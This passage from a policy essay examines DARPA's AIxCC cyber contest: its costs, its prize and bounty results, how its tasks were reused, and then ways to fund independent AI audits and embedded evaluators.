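DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of one successful submission, according to AIxCC slides, not the cost of finding a flaw. A submission could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle that links them. The seven teams spent $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successful submissions, many of them presumably for the same flaws. The spending comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found. A single efficient system would have cost less, since the teams duplicated one another's work. But neither figure includes the years spent building the systems or the organisers' work on the tasks.

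The top three teams in the final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, a total of about 24 times what it cost to run all seven systems. Prizes for the whole contest came to more than $29 million, according to DARPA.

For that money, DARPA got several strong teams competing to get the most out of the available models, which an ordinary test rarely provides. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much this added by running standard tools on the same tasks. Fuzzing, the random-input method that OSS-Fuzz uses, found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the contestants found 22 of the remaining 29. Two simple repair agents fixed 36 flaws between them, and the contestants fixed 16 that neither agent could. A tester with one basic scaffold would probably have underestimated what AI could do at the time.

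The ranking of the teams is a poorer guide to capability. One team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the software that submitted its work. Another team's central machine crashed, and its system then produced only inputs for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Zhang and colleagues think that a system that applied the standard tools reliably would have finished in the top three. They often could not tell from the contest's records, which the organisers had designed for live scoring, whether a system failed because of its AI or its supporting infrastructure.

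That analysis has its own conflict of interest. ARPA-H, the health research agency that ran the contest with DARPA, helped fund the analysis, as did a gift from Team Atlanta, the winner. Members of Team Atlanta also wrote much of it. They shared drafts with all seven finalists, and their conclusion that reliability mattered as much as technique does little to flatter their own team, but a study by people with no team in the final would be more reassuring.

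Donations gave the AI developers a modest influence on the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for their models, and about 94% of the teams' spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used an open-weight model that it had adapted itself. The teams may have preferred the best models, but free credits also made cheaper alternatives less attractive. The contest therefore provided little evidence of what someone could do with a model that no provider monitors.

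### After the contest

Teams had to agree to release their systems before they could accept prizes or enter the final (DARPA, 2024). AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now offers the seven systems, the tasks and the scoring software. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. The paper's replacement framework runs on local machines, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has adopted it.

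The tasks have been easier to reuse. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024) compared language models on the contest's altered version of Nginx, a widely used web server, and OpenAI's o1-preview did best. Fuzzing Brain, a finalist, turned about 40 tasks from the practice rounds into a benchmark that gives each model an hour per task. The organisers also planned an official benchmark called CRUMBS. Seven months after the final, AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still listed its data as "coming soon", because the organisers were handling the disclosure of real flaws.

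The released tasks are unlikely to challenge the best models for long. Standard tools from 2025 could already solve about half of them, and later models may have trained on the published answers. The tasks could remain useful for judging repairs, which are harder to grade than attacks. Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches that had passed every automatic check, and 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did. The models cost $120 and $222 to run, while the review took a person-week for each agent, or about $8,800 at IFP's rates. No prize pays for repeating that review every year.

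DARPA extended the contest without planting more flaws by setting aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported, which works out to $10,000 per flaw. Such a scheme can run for as long as someone pays the bounties, and it also improves security. As a test, it has the usual weaknesses of counting new flaws.

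### Audits that developers can't cancel

A developer can let a contract lapse, and grants and prizes run out, but when the law requires audits, as in Illinois SB 315, demand for them lasts as long as the law does. A developer can't skip a required audit in a year when money is short or it expects a bad result, so evaluators can hire permanent staff with some confidence.

The fees need not be large. If six developers each paid roughly $770,000 for one audit a year, the money would support a permanent team of ten test-builders at IFP's rates. The team could reuse its tasks across the six audits, as Irregular does with its customers.

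An audit requirement doesn't guarantee that any of this money goes to people who build tests. An auditor might check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, which means reading documents and interviewing staff. A company could pass such an audit by running a saturated test, if that was the test its framework required. The requirement would fund better tests only if auditors also had to check whether the tests could still detect the capability in question.

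A law can require audits without specifying who chooses the auditor. If the developer chooses, the law secures an income for auditors as a group, but each of them still has to win the developer's business. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, which gives them a reason to avoid offending their clients. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting fees from all developers and assigning auditors from an approved list. The industry would still pay, but no company could reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

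Voluntary promises are a less secure source of funding. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a signatory could drop its auditor without breaking any law. Evaluators may get work from it, but they would be unwise to hire permanent staff because of it.

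That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed embedding outside evaluators within AI companies, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This is the developers' most direct answer to the complaint that they evaluate their own models. An evaluator inside the company could test a model during development, with its safeguards off, while some outside testers get only a few days before release. But the evaluator would depend on the company for that access, and the company could withdraw it because the pledge is voluntary.

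An outside funder could afford to pay embedded evaluators. Placing two evaluators at each of the two companies would cost about $1.8 million a year at IFP's rates, a little over a third of what the AI Safety Fund gave out in its second round. A foundation or government that paid their salaries could also choose the evaluators and decide how long they stayed. It would still need the company to agree in writing that the evaluators could publish their findings without asking permission, as long as they left out details that would help attackers.
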